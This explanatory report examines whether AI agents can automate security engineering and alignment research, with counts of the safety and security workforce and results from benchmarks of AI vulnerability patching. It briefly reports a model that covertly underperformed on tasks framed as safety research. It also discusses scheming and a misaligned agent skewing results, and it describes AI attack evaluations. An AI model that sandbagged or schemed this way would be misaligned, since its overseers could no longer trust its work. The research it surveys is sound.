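# Can AI automate security engineering and AI safety research, and would human safety talent still be scarce?

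## The question and the work it concerns

Security engineering is the work of designing, testing, repairing and monitoring computer systems so that attackers cannot misuse them. AI safety research is the work of making AI systems behave as intended and checking whether they do. In this report, it is mostly alignment research, which studies whether a system pursues the goals its developers intended. Companies that train powerful models need both kinds of work, because they have to protect the models from theft and know how the models will behave. People in both fields now delegate part of their work to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools such as a terminal or a code editor to carry out long tasks.

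If agents can run a safety team's experiments and find bugs for a security team, does the shortage of skilled people end, or does it move to the tasks that remain? In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike, then co-head of an alignment team at OpenAI, said he expected teams to hand over one type of task after another, rather than one employee's job after another, while people concentrated on the rest. He wanted 99% or 99.9% of tasks automated, because only then would research output rise a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

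If people's time is the limit and agents cost almost nothing to run, a team that automates a share *p* of its work gets 1/(1 − *p*) times as much done: twice as much at 50%, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. This assumes that the remaining work does not grow. In an invented example, a security team spends 100 hours on each flaw it fixes, 60 of them on the search. If agents take over the search, the team spends 40 hours per flaw and fixes 2.5 times as many. If sorting through the agents' reports then adds 20 hours per fixed flaw, the team fixes only about 1.7 times as many, and it is now short of people who can sort reports and repair flaws.

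Researchers already disagree about which skills would be scarce. David Demitri Africa, an alignment researcher, argues that as experiments become easier to carry out, senior people with good taste and a sense of direction become much more valuable, and that funders should stop paying for implementation capacity. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) suggests that taste may not stay so valuable, because agents that can easily try a very large number of ideas might stumble on what a researcher with excellent taste would have picked. The bottleneck would then be evaluating whether an experiment's result should be believed. Both could be right about different parts of the work, so it helps to consider those parts separately.

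### The stages of the work

Security work on a piece of software runs roughly as follows. The right-hand column gives a demanding standard, which an agent meets only if a person no longer has to repeat its work.

| Stage | The work | What would count as automating it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Deciding which attacks a system must withstand, and building it so that one failure does not expose everything | An agent's design survives attack by independent experts, including attacks that nobody listed beforehand |
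| Finding flaws | Reading code, or feeding a program hostile inputs, until something breaks | An agent finds vulnerabilities as well as a skilled tester does, with few false alarms |
| Triage | Checking whether a reported flaw is real, how serious it is and who must fix it | Maintainers act on the agent's verdict without redoing the check |
| Coordinated disclosure | Telling the maintainers privately and giving them time for a fix before publication | An agent reaches the right people with a usable report and agrees a date with them |
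| Repair | Changing the code so that the attack fails and everything else still works | Maintainers accept the agent's patch without rewriting it |
| Deployment | Getting the repaired version onto the machines that run the old one | Systems update safely without an operator deciding case by case |
| Monitoring | Watching running systems for attacks and responding | An agent tells attacks from ordinary activity and contains them in time |

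Finding flaws is the easiest of these tasks to test, since a demonstration attack either works or fails. Disclosure and deployment depend on how quickly other people act. A volunteer maintainer reads reports when there is time, and a hospital cannot restart its machines at will, so agents that find flaws faster than anyone repairs them add to the backlog. Marius Hobbhahn (2025), in *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, expects a similar lag even with very capable AI, because a single improvement in hardware or physical security, or a change in an organisation's habits, can take months or years.

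Safety research starts with choosing which danger to study and which lines of work should get people and computing time. An agent would have automated this choice if a research group could follow the agent's agenda and later find that it had backed the right lines. This test is slow and not very reliable. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, counts steering a body of research among the tasks on which human judgement tends to go wrong.

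The next stage is building the measure, a test or score used as a proxy for good behaviour. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that it can only be a proxy, because nobody can put a model into every situation it might meet. OpenAI combines fixed test sets for known failures, observation of models in training and in use, and agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. The fixed tests become less reliable as models improve, because a more capable model may recognise that a scenario is artificial when its predecessor did not. To automate this stage, an agent would have to build a test whose scores predict behaviour outside the test, without needing a person to confirm that they do.

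Running experiments covers writing the code, training the models and collecting the scores. An agent would have automated this work if, given a question and a measure, it returned a result that others could reproduce. Interpreting that result is a separate task. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a "model organism", a model in which researchers deliberately produce a flaw to study it, and ask how much an experiment on it reveals about the next system a company wants to deploy. An agent would have automated interpretation if its conclusions held up in new settings at least as often as those of good human researchers.

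The last stage is the overall safety assessment, which combines all the evidence to judge how likely an AI system is to be safe. Bowkis and colleagues define it more narrowly as a calibrated estimate of the probability that the next generation of agent is not scheming, where scheming means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. Calibrated means that, of many systems rated 95% likely to be safe, about 95% are. This stage would count as automated only if a company could justifiably release a system on an agent's assessment alone. The company cannot use trial and error to find out whether the agent's assessments are reliable enough, because one wrong release could do the damage that the assessment is meant to prevent.

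The order in which agents take over these stages affects the people who now do them. In the early phase that Bowkis and colleagues sketch, agents raise scores, generate test environments and monitor other models, while humans set the targets and put the assessment together. Later, agents propose the metrics and new lines of research, and increasingly write the assessments. Humans then act like a funding body that reviews the results of a grant. So a shortage of experimenters might first become a shortage of people who can design measures, and then of people who can judge work they could not have done themselves.

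### What makes a task easy to hand over

A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts agree on whether the work meets them. Fuzzy tasks, such as judging what a research paper implies, lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus. But human judgement is systematically flawed on hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted that light travelled through a medium called the luminiferous aether, despite a lack of evidence for it. Physicists corrected the mistake by experiment, which alignment researchers have fewer chances to do safely.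 The argument of Bowkis and colleagues centres on the undetected errors that could result.

More of the work in alignment research is hard to score than in capability research. A developer who wants a model to be better at coding can score it on coding problems, change the training and score it again. An alignment researcher wants to know whether a model will do something harmful once deployed, and cannot measure that in advance. Automation has gone furthest in the parts of alignment that do have usable scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had their agents work on deception, flattery and similar failures because public benchmarks for them exist. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, wants more such benchmarks, so that AI improves at safety research as quickly as at capability research, but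 leaves people to decide which scores are worth raising and whether a technique will still work on smarter models.

A single task can also have both crisp and fuzzy parts. An agent that attacks a model to expose its weaknesses has a fairly crisp goal, but it has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to set up the scenario and how to interpret ambiguous replies. A person who checks only the final score accepts those decisions without reviewing them.

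Hobbhahn draws a different distinction, based on who designed the procedure. In pipeline automation, people work out a protocol and AI executes it with some adaptation. In research automation, AI takes over a growing share of the ideas as well as the execution. For example, in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, researchers can break a model's internal activity into "features" and label each one according to the inputs that activate it. An AI that labels a million features this way is automating a pipeline. It would be doing research if it devised a better labelling method and rigorously compared the two, and much harder research if it invented a new framework to replace features altogether.

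In 2025 Hobbhahn thought that many safety pipelines were ready for automation, but he was much more sceptical about automating research. He expected research automation to progress from well-scoped tasks of 30 minutes, through tasks of four hours and then eight or more, to projects of months in which the AI makes almost all the decisions. Agents have since made some progress along this path. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* describes a large study in which 936 agents took studies from literature review to publication on themes that people had picked. Their work showed good rigour but few new concepts. Even at the highest level of pipeline automation that Hobbhahn describes, humans steer and verify. He expects safety researchers to spend their time judging the output of many automated researchers and writing projects clear enough to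 hand to them, and he advises building good metrics and project lists early.

Owen Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, sorts the work by its product:

- **Empirical research** designs and runs experiments, for a given notion of what alignment is. An example is finding out which training methods raise an alignment score. Cotton-Barratt considers it the most obvious fit for the abilities AI is now gaining. Since it needs much the same skills as capability research, he expects it to arrive anyway and sees little need to hurry it.
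- **Conceptual research** works out what to aim for and how to measure it. He puts the design of benchmarks here, although in practice it is often the hardest part of an empirical project. Automating this work is trickier, because there is no verifiable signal of progress to train on.
- **Direct alignment work** makes a particular system more aligned: engineering, where empirical research is science. Some of it already runs on AI, for instance training in which a model's feedback takes the place of human ratings. At the far end he imagines a system that is aligned enough to want to become more so and reflects on each change to itself.

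He keeps these apart partly because subtle misalignment in the automated system could do different amounts of damage in each. In empirical research, a misaligned agent can slow the work or skew its results. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, relays an OpenAI finding that one of its models did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capability work, though it is unclear whether this was strategic. In conceptual research, the damage would spread further, since a bad metric misdirects every experiment that optimises for it. Direct work acts on the next model itself. Cotton-Barratt warns that a system steering its own improvement has to start close enough to good values, and that nobody may be able to tell whether it does.

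The types also depend on each other. Forethought's *Three types of automated alignment work* raises the possibility that developers are better at training aligned systems than at measuring alignment. If so, optimising for the best available metric could produce a less aligned system than following their best guess about training. Direct work might in principle produce an entirely safe system, but without better concepts, developers would have to ask again with each new generation whether the old techniques still apply. On this view, AI that did conceptual research well would more or less finish the job, because it could prepare the automation of everything else. Conceptual research is therefore the most valuable type to automate, though it also has the weakest signal of progress.

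### How the plan arose

Leike set out the basic proposal in *Alignment MVP* (March 2022). He argued that humans can solve only a tiny fraction of all problems, and that a permanent solution to alignment may not be among them. He therefore suggested the smaller goal of building an AI system aligned well enough to speed up research on aligning more capable ones, much as a start-up first builds a "minimal viable product".

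OpenAI adopted a version of this in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, with four years to solve the central technical problems and 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. Existing methods depended on people's ability to supervise a model, and OpenAI expected this supervision to fail once models were much smarter than people. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it at enormous scale. Leike left in May 2024 over the priority the company gave to safety, as Longterm Wiki's *Jan Leike* records, and OpenAI dissolved the team less than a year after announcing it. Leike now leads alignment work at Anthropic.

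The plan continued after the team disbanded. In 2025, as agents became able to write and run experiments, Hobbhahn urged safety researchers to start automating with the models they had. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) addressed the problem of evaluation and argued that much empirical alignment work resembles normal science, while conceptual work is harder to check. Anthropic published its first experiment with automated alignment researchers in April 2026 and a second in August. Its *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) justified the work by the need for safety research to keep pace as AI begins to build itself. In November, frmsaul called using AI to speed up safety research the laboratories' main alignment strategy. Leike has also restated the case, proposing to put thousands of researcher-years of AI labour into the problem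 within months. Scene Wiki's *Jan Leike* summarises his post and raises a fair objection, that the plan works only if today's alignment is deep and if there is a period when systems are simple enough to align fully but capable enough to help.

### The kinds of evidence

Workforce counts and interviews can show how scarce people are now, though they lag behind the technology. Controlled tests are the best guide to what an agent can do on a defined task, but they favour clear-cut tasks because those can be scored. Field records are needed to show what happens after an agent finds a flaw and how much human work follows. Case studies of open-ended research follow a few projects closely enough to reveal bad judgement that a score would miss, but they cover too few projects to establish a general rate. Company records cover real work on a large scale, but companies choose what to publish, so outside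 audits carry extra weight. Economic models trace how automating one task changes the value of another, and their answers are only as good as their assumptions about how the tasks fit together. Arguments are the main resource for assessing systems that do not exist yet. Incident reports prove that a given failure can happen in practice, but not how often it does.

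## Counts and interviews: how scarce safety and security talent is

A skill can be scarce in three senses. Employers may find nobody acceptable for a funded job at the pay they offer. They may bid up pay by competing for the same few people. Or work may go undone because nobody competent is free to do it. These often don't occur together. A hospital with one overworked security engineer and no budget for a second has no vacancy and pays no premium, but its servers still go unpatched. If other engineers are looking for work, the hospital lacks money, not talent, so undone work is evidence of scarce talent only when a bigger budget would not fix it.

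The work that isn't getting done matters most for automation, because agents could take on some of it. It is also the hardest to count, because no one records jobs that were never advertised.

### How many people work on AI safety

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a forum post, counts the people working in the field organisation by organisation. An earlier estimate by the same author put the field at about 400 full-time equivalents (one person working full time, or two working half time) in 2022. About 300 of them did technical research and 100 did other work, such as policy and advocacy. The estimate for 2025 was about 1,100, with 600 in technical research and 500 in other work.

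The author listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations and estimated the staff of each from its team page, LinkedIn and its published work. The author describes the final number for each as an intuitive guess. The larger technical entries include the UK's AI Security Institute with 50 people, Anthropic with 40, METR (which measures what AI models can do) with 31 and Google DeepMind with 30, while OpenAI is listed with 15.

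The rise from 400 to 1,100 in three years is growth of 40% a year, but this is probably an overestimate because the second count included more organisations. The curves that the author fitted to the 2025 list show slower growth, 21% a year for technical staff and about 30% for the rest. They understate growth because they assume that each organisation had its present staff from its first day. Google DeepMind, for example, counts as 30 safety researchers in 2010, which makes the early field look too large.

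The 2025 total is probably too low as well. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* counted only teams that work on safety full time, and its author accepted that many other employees might do some safety work. Commenters were surprised by the small numbers for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and one put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40. A reader of another copy of the post thought dozens of organisations were missing. Another reader noticed that the new post had raised the figures for past years, and estimated that the true current count might be 50% to 100% higher, which would mean 900 to 1,200 technical staff. The author thought a change of model explained some of the revision.

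The list hardly covers security. Its "AI security" category has five organisations with 21 people in total, and its rule for large companies seems to leave out the engineers who protect models from theft.

There is no good count of people working on AI safety in 2026. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of posts and documents its author could find in late April, calls for someone to publish a reliable headcount. The latest estimate its author considered high-quality is from 2023. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) suggested from a rough look at company staffing that the people working on AI safety, perhaps a few hundred, might fit on one transatlantic flight. Extending the 2025 count at its own fitted growth rates gives about 1,400 people for 2026, but this extrapolates from guesses.

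### Many juniors, few people to supervise them

Headcount alone cannot show scarcity, since a small field might already employ everyone it can use. MATS Research, which runs a fellowship for new safety researchers, therefore held 23 interviews in the last quarter of 2025 with hiring managers, research leads and funders at organisations including AI companies, think tanks and government bodies.

The interviewees saw many talented juniors entering the field and too few senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of the work drops, so an organisation with money for another hire may still be unable to use one. If it has four senior researchers who can each supervise three people well, a thirteenth junior, however talented, takes attention away from the other twelve.

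Organisations respond by hiring people who need almost no supervision, most of whom are already experienced. Because they don't have time to rescue a bad hire, they also give less weight to degrees, interviews and even publications than to a recommendation from a known colleague who has worked with the candidate. Some said a three-month fellowship project was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who does well only under close guidance.

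The supply of juniors is large. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, between 2,000 and 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, about twice as many as the whole field employed in the 2025 count. Many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Of the MATS fellows who took part before 2025, 80% went on to work in AI safety, by the programme's own account. If the same share of the 2026 fellows stayed, at least 1,600 people would be looking for jobs in the field. Other programmes probably do less well than MATS, according to the review, but a field short of supervisors would struggle to absorb even half that number.

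So the shortage in technical safety research is mostly of the third kind, work left undone. Vacancies understate it, because an organisation that cannot supervise new staff may never advertise. However, some larger organisations told MATS Research that they had room for more people but could not get the headcount approved internally.

Other roles have different shortages. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* identifies research managers as especially hard to find, although they need not be great researchers themselves. Only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on grants for AI safety, and a former grantmaker cited in the review reports that they leave promising opportunities unfunded for lack of time. Openings for generalists, such as in operations, can attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet the employer's expectations. Nearly half of the AI company posts on the large job board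 run by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours called for information security skills, but very few programmes train people for that work.

Employers' present demand may not last. MATS Research found the strongest demand for "Iterators", researchers who quickly run experiments within an established line of work. Agents are already taking over this part of research. Most of the technical organisations expected to value people who create new lines of research more highly within two years. Interviewees also said that senior engineers get much more out of AI tools than juniors do, because juniors often accept badly designed code that someone later has to rewrite. When a reader asked how similar forecasts MATS made in 2024 had held up, the reply was that nobody had formally checked.

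The interviews behind this picture are few, and MATS chose the organisations. The write-up gives impressions rather than percentages and covers governance thinly. MATS raises money to train the juniors whose prospects it describes. The review adds less independent support than it seems, because its author took the mentoring argument largely from the MATS interviews and warned that most sections rely on MATS and its co-director, Ryan Kidd. Kidd also supplied data for the headcount. However, the review cites separate research by BlueDot, a training organisation, that reached the same conclusion about senior staff.

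Asking only employers is also a problem. They report that few candidates are good enough, but *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* points out that even the best assessments predict job performance only moderately well, and that fellowship staff with thousands of applications have little time for each. They probably turn away some competent people, in which case the field is partly short of ways to recognise talent.

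### The security "workforce gap"

There is far more data on security talent, but estimates of the shortage vary widely. Ross (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Entry-Level Cybersecurity Jobs*, cites published estimates of 2.8, 3.5, 4 and 4.8 million people worldwide and concludes that nobody knows the exact number.

The figure of 4.8 million came from ISC2, a membership body that certifies security professionals. ISC2 (2024) defined its workforce gap as demand minus supply:

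gap = (jobs wanted − current workers) − (entrants − leavers)

Here "jobs wanted" means the number of security staff organisations would like to employ over the next year. If they would like 1,000 and have 800, they are 200 short. If 80 people will then enter the field and 30 will leave, the gap is 200 − 50 = 150. ISC2 based its American estimate on surveys, official statistics and past trends. It used that estimate as the baseline for the rest of the world because most countries had no reliable outside figures.

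ISC2's method gave a gap of 4,763,963 cybersecurity workers in 2024, according to Government Technology. Computer Weekly's *Cyber workforce must almost double to meet global talent need* compared that gap with a workforce of 5.5 million and reported that the workforce had to grow by 87%. But ISC2's method note shows that it counts China and India in the gap but not in the workforce, so the percentage compares different sets of countries.

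Critics objected mainly to the implication that jobs were plentiful. Bradbury (2024), in *ISC2 Workforce Gap Metric Infuriates Cybersecurity Pros*, reported that Ira Winkler, an early ISC2 member, complained that ISC2 was promoting this story while experienced people spent six months to more than a year looking for work. The gap ISC2 reported had grown by 19% in a year when the active workforce grew by 0.1%. Others told Bradbury that some advertised jobs do not exist, and that ISC2 benefits from the belief that more certificate holders are needed because it sells certificates. ISC2 replied that other organisations already count jobs and that it wanted to keep the discussion focused on growth.

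One security manager in the same article thought both sides were right. The manager's company found it had too few people every time it measured its needs, but it had no openings and no funding for more staff. The gap measures how much work people inside organisations think is left undone. It doesn't count unfilled posts or account for whether anyone would pay for the extra staff.

ISC2 has since dropped the estimate. *Cybersecurity Professionals Navigate Evolving Workplaces While Seizing New Opportunities* (ISC2, 2025) explains that respondents in 2024 and 2025 ranked the need for critical skills above the need for more people. A separate ISC2 summary (2025) described the old measure as counting the "perceived number of additional people needed". In the new survey, 59% of respondents reported critical or significant skills needs in their teams, up from 44% a year earlier, while 34% thought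 their staffing was about right. SANS's *The Cybersecurity Talent Shortage Narrative Is Wrong* (2026), which surveyed about 1,000 people, likewise reported that 60% of organisations felt their teams lacked the right skills. SANS sells security training, so it too has an interest in the result.

Official statistics show a smaller shortage. In the United States, CyberSeek (2025), a jobs database run by the trade association CompTIA with partners, put the supply of workers at 74% of demand. NCSES's *Cybersecurity Workforce Supply and Demand Report* (2024), which the research institute RTI wrote for a federal statistics agency, criticises both CyberSeek and ISC2 for relying on data and methods that outsiders cannot see. It puts the American workforce between 164,000 and 3.5 million, depending on which occupations count as security work. This twentyfold range makes it hard to estimate the shortage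 precisely.

The UK government's *Cyber security skills in the UK labour market 2025* (2025) estimates an annual shortfall of 3,800 people, since the market needed 12,900 more and 9,100 entered it. That shortfall is under 3% of a workforce of about 143,000. The 2022 report estimated a shortfall of 14,100.

| Shortage | Where it comes from | What the number counts | Nearest sense of scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
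| 4.8 million | ISC2, world, 2024 | Extra staff that organisations would like, after expected entrants and leavers | Work left undone, as insiders see it |
| 570,000 | CyberSeek, US, as NCSES cites it | Job openings over the twelve months to August 2023 | Unfilled posts, mixed with posts that employers later filled |
| 14,000–55,000 | NCSES, US, 2024 | Advertisements on commercial job sites at one time | Unfilled posts |
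| 3,800 | UK government, 2025 report | A year's extra demand minus a year's new entrants | Unfilled posts |

The two American counts of openings differ at least tenfold, but much of the gap may come from the different periods they cover. If each of the 570,000 advertisements posted over a year stayed up for one month, about 47,500 would be visible at once, which is within the range NCSES found. Neither count measures how many employers failed to find anyone.

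Vacancy trends also differ between the UK and the United States. UK advertisements for core security roles fell by 33% in 2024, and the share of security firms' vacancies that were hard to fill fell from 70% to 54%. In the United States, NIST's *New CyberSeek Updates Reveal 57,000 Increase in Cybersecurity Job Openings* (2025) reported rising demand. The most recent UK figures cover only firms that sell security products and services, where employment is still growing. The UK government's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) counts 69,600 full-time equivalents at these firms, about 3% more than a year before, while revenue rose by 11%.

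Beginners have trouble getting into security, as they do in AI safety. Only 17% of UK advertisements for security jobs in 2024 were open to people with less than a year's experience, down from 25% in 2022, and 63% asked for two to six years. NCSES also found few entry-level openings in the United States, even though American colleges awarded 271% more degrees and certificates in the core security subject in 2022 than in 2012. NCSES suggests the country may have enough new workers but lack clear routes into the jobs. Employers interviewed for the UK government blamed the cost of training and graduates' salary expectations and lack of job-ready skills.

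### Pay and budgets

Employers may be in a bidding war for some security specialists, but not for most of the profession, or pay would be rising faster. In the ISC2 survey, 20% of respondents had received no rise in the past year, 57% a rise of between 1% and 9%, and 20% a rise of more than 10%. The median salary in UK advertisements for core roles was £55,000.

Pay for safety researchers is harder to judge because neither MATS Research nor *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* gives salary figures. Evidence of competition from capability teams, which make models more powerful, is only indirect. Olson described spending on safety roles as close to a rounding error compared with spending on capability, and a commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimated that the number of capability staff was growing by 30% to 40% a year, faster than the number of technical safety staff. Both comparisons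 are rough, and neither shows that capability teams hire people away from safety. The companies' own records would be better evidence of staff moving between the two.

Tight budgets explain much of the shortage in security. A third of ISC2's respondents worked at organisations without the budget to staff their teams adequately, and 39% reported hiring freezes. When asked why their teams lacked skills, 30% said they could not find people with those skills and 29% said they could not afford enough people. Cheap agents could help with both problems, by doing more of the ordinary work at organisations short of money and by supplying expert judgement at those that cannot find experts. AI tools also create some work that requires such judgement. ISC2 (2026) found that about two-thirds of participants were spending more time deciding when to trust AI output.

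The same 2025 survey is the closest available measure of security work left undone. In it, 26% of respondents said skills shortages had led to oversights in procedures, 24% to misconfigured systems, and 24% to parts of their organisation being under-secured. These figures are the opinions of 16,029 people who answered an online questionnaire in July and August 2025. A third of them were in the United States. Only 5% held junior posts and 3% were out of work, so the survey included few people who were struggling to get hired. Workplace surveys also miss the volunteers who maintain open-source software, many of whom are overloaded, because they have no employer to report a vacancy.

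## Controlled tests of AI in finding and repairing software flaws

Researchers can test agents on some of the security work that short-staffed teams leave undone. They give the agent a program with a known flaw, either from the project's history or planted for the test, and a fixed budget of time or money. Software then checks the result. Because the researchers know where the flaws are, they can also count the ones the agent missed, which nobody can do with a program in ordinary use.

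Finding a flaw is easy to score because software can run the agent's input and check whether the program crashes in the expected way. A repair is harder to score because it must ensure that no input triggers the flaw and preserve the program's other behavior, but tests can try only some inputs. *Vul4Py* (2026), a set of 100 flaws from 60 Python projects, has two automatic checks for each flaw. The security check uses the test that the developers added with their own fix, which fails on the flawed version and passes on the repaired one. The project's ordinary tests must pass on both versions. *PatchIsland* (2026) calls a patch that passes such checks "plausible" and reserves "correct" for one that removes the cause, because a plausible patch may have stopped the crash by deleting an important function.

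Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, give an example from the programming language PHP. A function that builds a range of values crashed on certain mixtures of input types. The developers corrected how it recognised those types. A more defensive patch instead raised an error whenever a type looked wrong. Both patches stopped the crash and passed PHP's existing tests, but the defensive one also rejected mixtures that PHP is meant to accept, which would have broken programs that relied on them.

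### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, was the largest competition in finding and repairing software flaws automatically. Its final took place in August 2025. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reconstructed the final from the organisers' database and the teams' code. Several of these researchers had competed, some on the winning team.

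Seven of the 42 teams that entered each built a system that had to work for about 143 hours without human help, on a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The systems searched 53 challenge projects based on open-source software in C and Java, in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of the flaws themselves, modelling them on old ones, so that the language models could not have seen the answers in training. A patch earned up to six points, and proof that a flaw existed earned up to two, because a patch saves developers more time.

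According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), up from 37% and 25% at the semifinal a year earlier. The average patch took 45 minutes. These totals combine the results of all seven systems, so a single system would probably find and patch fewer flaws. DARPA also counted 18 flaws that the systems found but nobody had planted, with 11 patches, while Zhang and colleagues later counted 25, with 12 patched.

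DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, but it counted any single success as a task, such as a proof, a patch or a correct verdict on a bug report. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending as $359,000, which would mean about 2,360 successes at $152 each. That is far more than seven teams could have had on 63 flaws without duplicates, and Zhang and colleagues mention one system that produced over 1,200 proofs of the same flaw. Dividing the spending by the 43 flaws that somebody patched gives about $8,300 each. A single team would pay less per flaw, since the seven systems repeated one another's work, but $152 is probably much too low for a repaired flaw.

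The final also tested triage. The organisers sent out 13 bug reports, eight real and five false. One system judged ten correctly and another judged nine. A system that called every report real would have judged eight correctly.

Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues found 34 by ordinary fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs until it crashes. Language models helped most when an input had to follow a complicated format, or when the system had information about which code had just changed. Reliability made more of a difference to how the teams ranked. Two strong systems stalled partway through, probably because compiling one large project filled about a terabyte of disk. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system applying standard techniques reliably could have finished in the top three.

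The teams released their systems as open-source software, and DARPA offered another $1.4 million for using them on important real software. According to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, by March 2026 the teams had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Linux, Android and the database engine SQLite, and had earned $830,000. They first had to adapt the systems to produce reports that maintainers could read, because the contest's scoring software had needed only data.

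### Attack skill since the competition

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of AISI's expert-level security exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. AISI has also built simulated company networks for models to attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In May, AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed it in six of ten attempts, and a second network, which no model had solved before, in three of ten.

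AISI also tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by the time a person would need. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the faster trend, though it is unclear whether this was a new trend or a single jump.

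These tests measure skill at attack, so they are only indirect evidence about defence. The simulated networks were small and undefended, and the model started with access to them. A defender has to close every route while keeping the system running, because an attacker needs only one that works. A model that can carry out a 20-hour attack probably understands flaws well enough to help repair them, but its skill at repair has to be tested separately.

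### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

In the main repair tests of 2026, the best agents usually stopped the original crash, but only about 60% to 70% of their attempts produced a patch that also passed a stricter check.

Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) reused the 63 flaws from the DARPA final that the team had won. It tested ten combinations of coding agent and model, giving each the code, an input that caused the crash, the crash log and three attempts per flaw. Team members then reviewed the patches by hand. Zhang and colleagues had earlier done the same with an older model. Le and colleagues used 112 old flaws from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, along with the tests that each project's developers had written for their own fix. *PatchBench* (2026) checked both security, more broadly, and the program's behaviour.

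| Test | Agent | Passed the basic check | Passed the stricter check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 63 flaws | Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 84% | 52%, by hand review |
| Team Atlanta, the same 63 flaws | Best of ten combinations, February 2026 | About 89% | About 71%, by hand review |
| Le and colleagues, 112 flaws | OpenCode with Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 61%, by developers' tests |
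| *PatchBench* | Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 59%, by security and behaviour checks |

The basic check is that the original crash no longer happens. In the first two rows, the patched program also had to pass the project's existing tests.

Maintainers most need to know how many of the patches that look fine are wrong. For Team Atlanta's agents, it was between 20% and 40%. In the test by Le and colleagues, 33% of the patches by Opus 4.7 that stopped the crash failed the developers' tests, compared with 44% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.0. The overall pass rate on the developers' tests rose by 17 points, from 44% to 61%, while the rate of stopping the crash rose by 12 points. Le and colleagues call the improvement in developers' tests marginal, but it looks larger than that.

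Better models seem to account for most of the progress. In *PatchBench*, GPT-5 solved 42% of tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 58% with the same agent software. Atlantis, the specialised system that won DARPA's final, solved 48%.

Team Atlanta sorted its 145 wrong patches by cause, sometimes assigning a patch more than one cause. The most common fault, with 55 entries, was changing the program's normal behaviour. For example, several agents correctly added a missing check but also made the function stop early, so it skipped later work. In another 38 entries, the patch treated the symptom, for example by enlarging a block of memory when the real error was in the calculation that overfilled it. In 28 entries, the agent found the right defect but wrote a check that was too weak.

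A further 30 entries look more like design mistakes. In the network analyser Wireshark, many agents relied on a length that the sender of a packet can falsify. In a flaw modelled on one in the logging library Log4j2, many agents restricted a risky lookup feature to approved protocols, when the right fix was to turn it off. Both errors come from misjudging what a program can safely trust, which a designer has to decide before anyone writes the code. They are only indirect evidence of how well agents design secure systems, because no agent in these tests had to design one for independent experts to attack.

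Real attackers also look for ways around a patch, which a fixed test cannot do. In *P2Patch* (2026), an agent attacks each patch that has passed its checks. It got around these patches in 41% of runs across 101 known flaws in C/C++ and Java. Using these failures to improve the patches raised their score on separate security tests from 0.781 to 0.847. Team Atlanta tried a cheaper method, having a model compare patches from several agents and pick one. Its picks did at least as well as the best single agent's patches, and three candidates were about enough.

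Agents do much worse on difficult flaws. The security company 1Password had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 write 6,080 patches for six recent flaws. *AI patches fail to fix flaws, 1Password study finds* (Tarre, 2026) reports that 26.0% closed the flaw cleanly, while 53.9% failed to close it, introduced a new one, or both. The rest presumably closed it but changed what the program did. These rates may not be typical. According to CyberScoop, the researchers chose high-impact, highly complex flaws, and some prompts mixed correct and incorrect information.

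The type of flaw may be a poor guide to difficulty. In *Why LLMs Fail*, Al-Maamari (2026) judged 24.8% of 319 AI-written patches for 64 Java flaws fully correct. The rate was highest for infinite loops, at 45%. But DARPA's finalists and the agents that Zhang and colleagues tested for comparison all failed to patch the same seven Java flaws, four of which were infinite loops.

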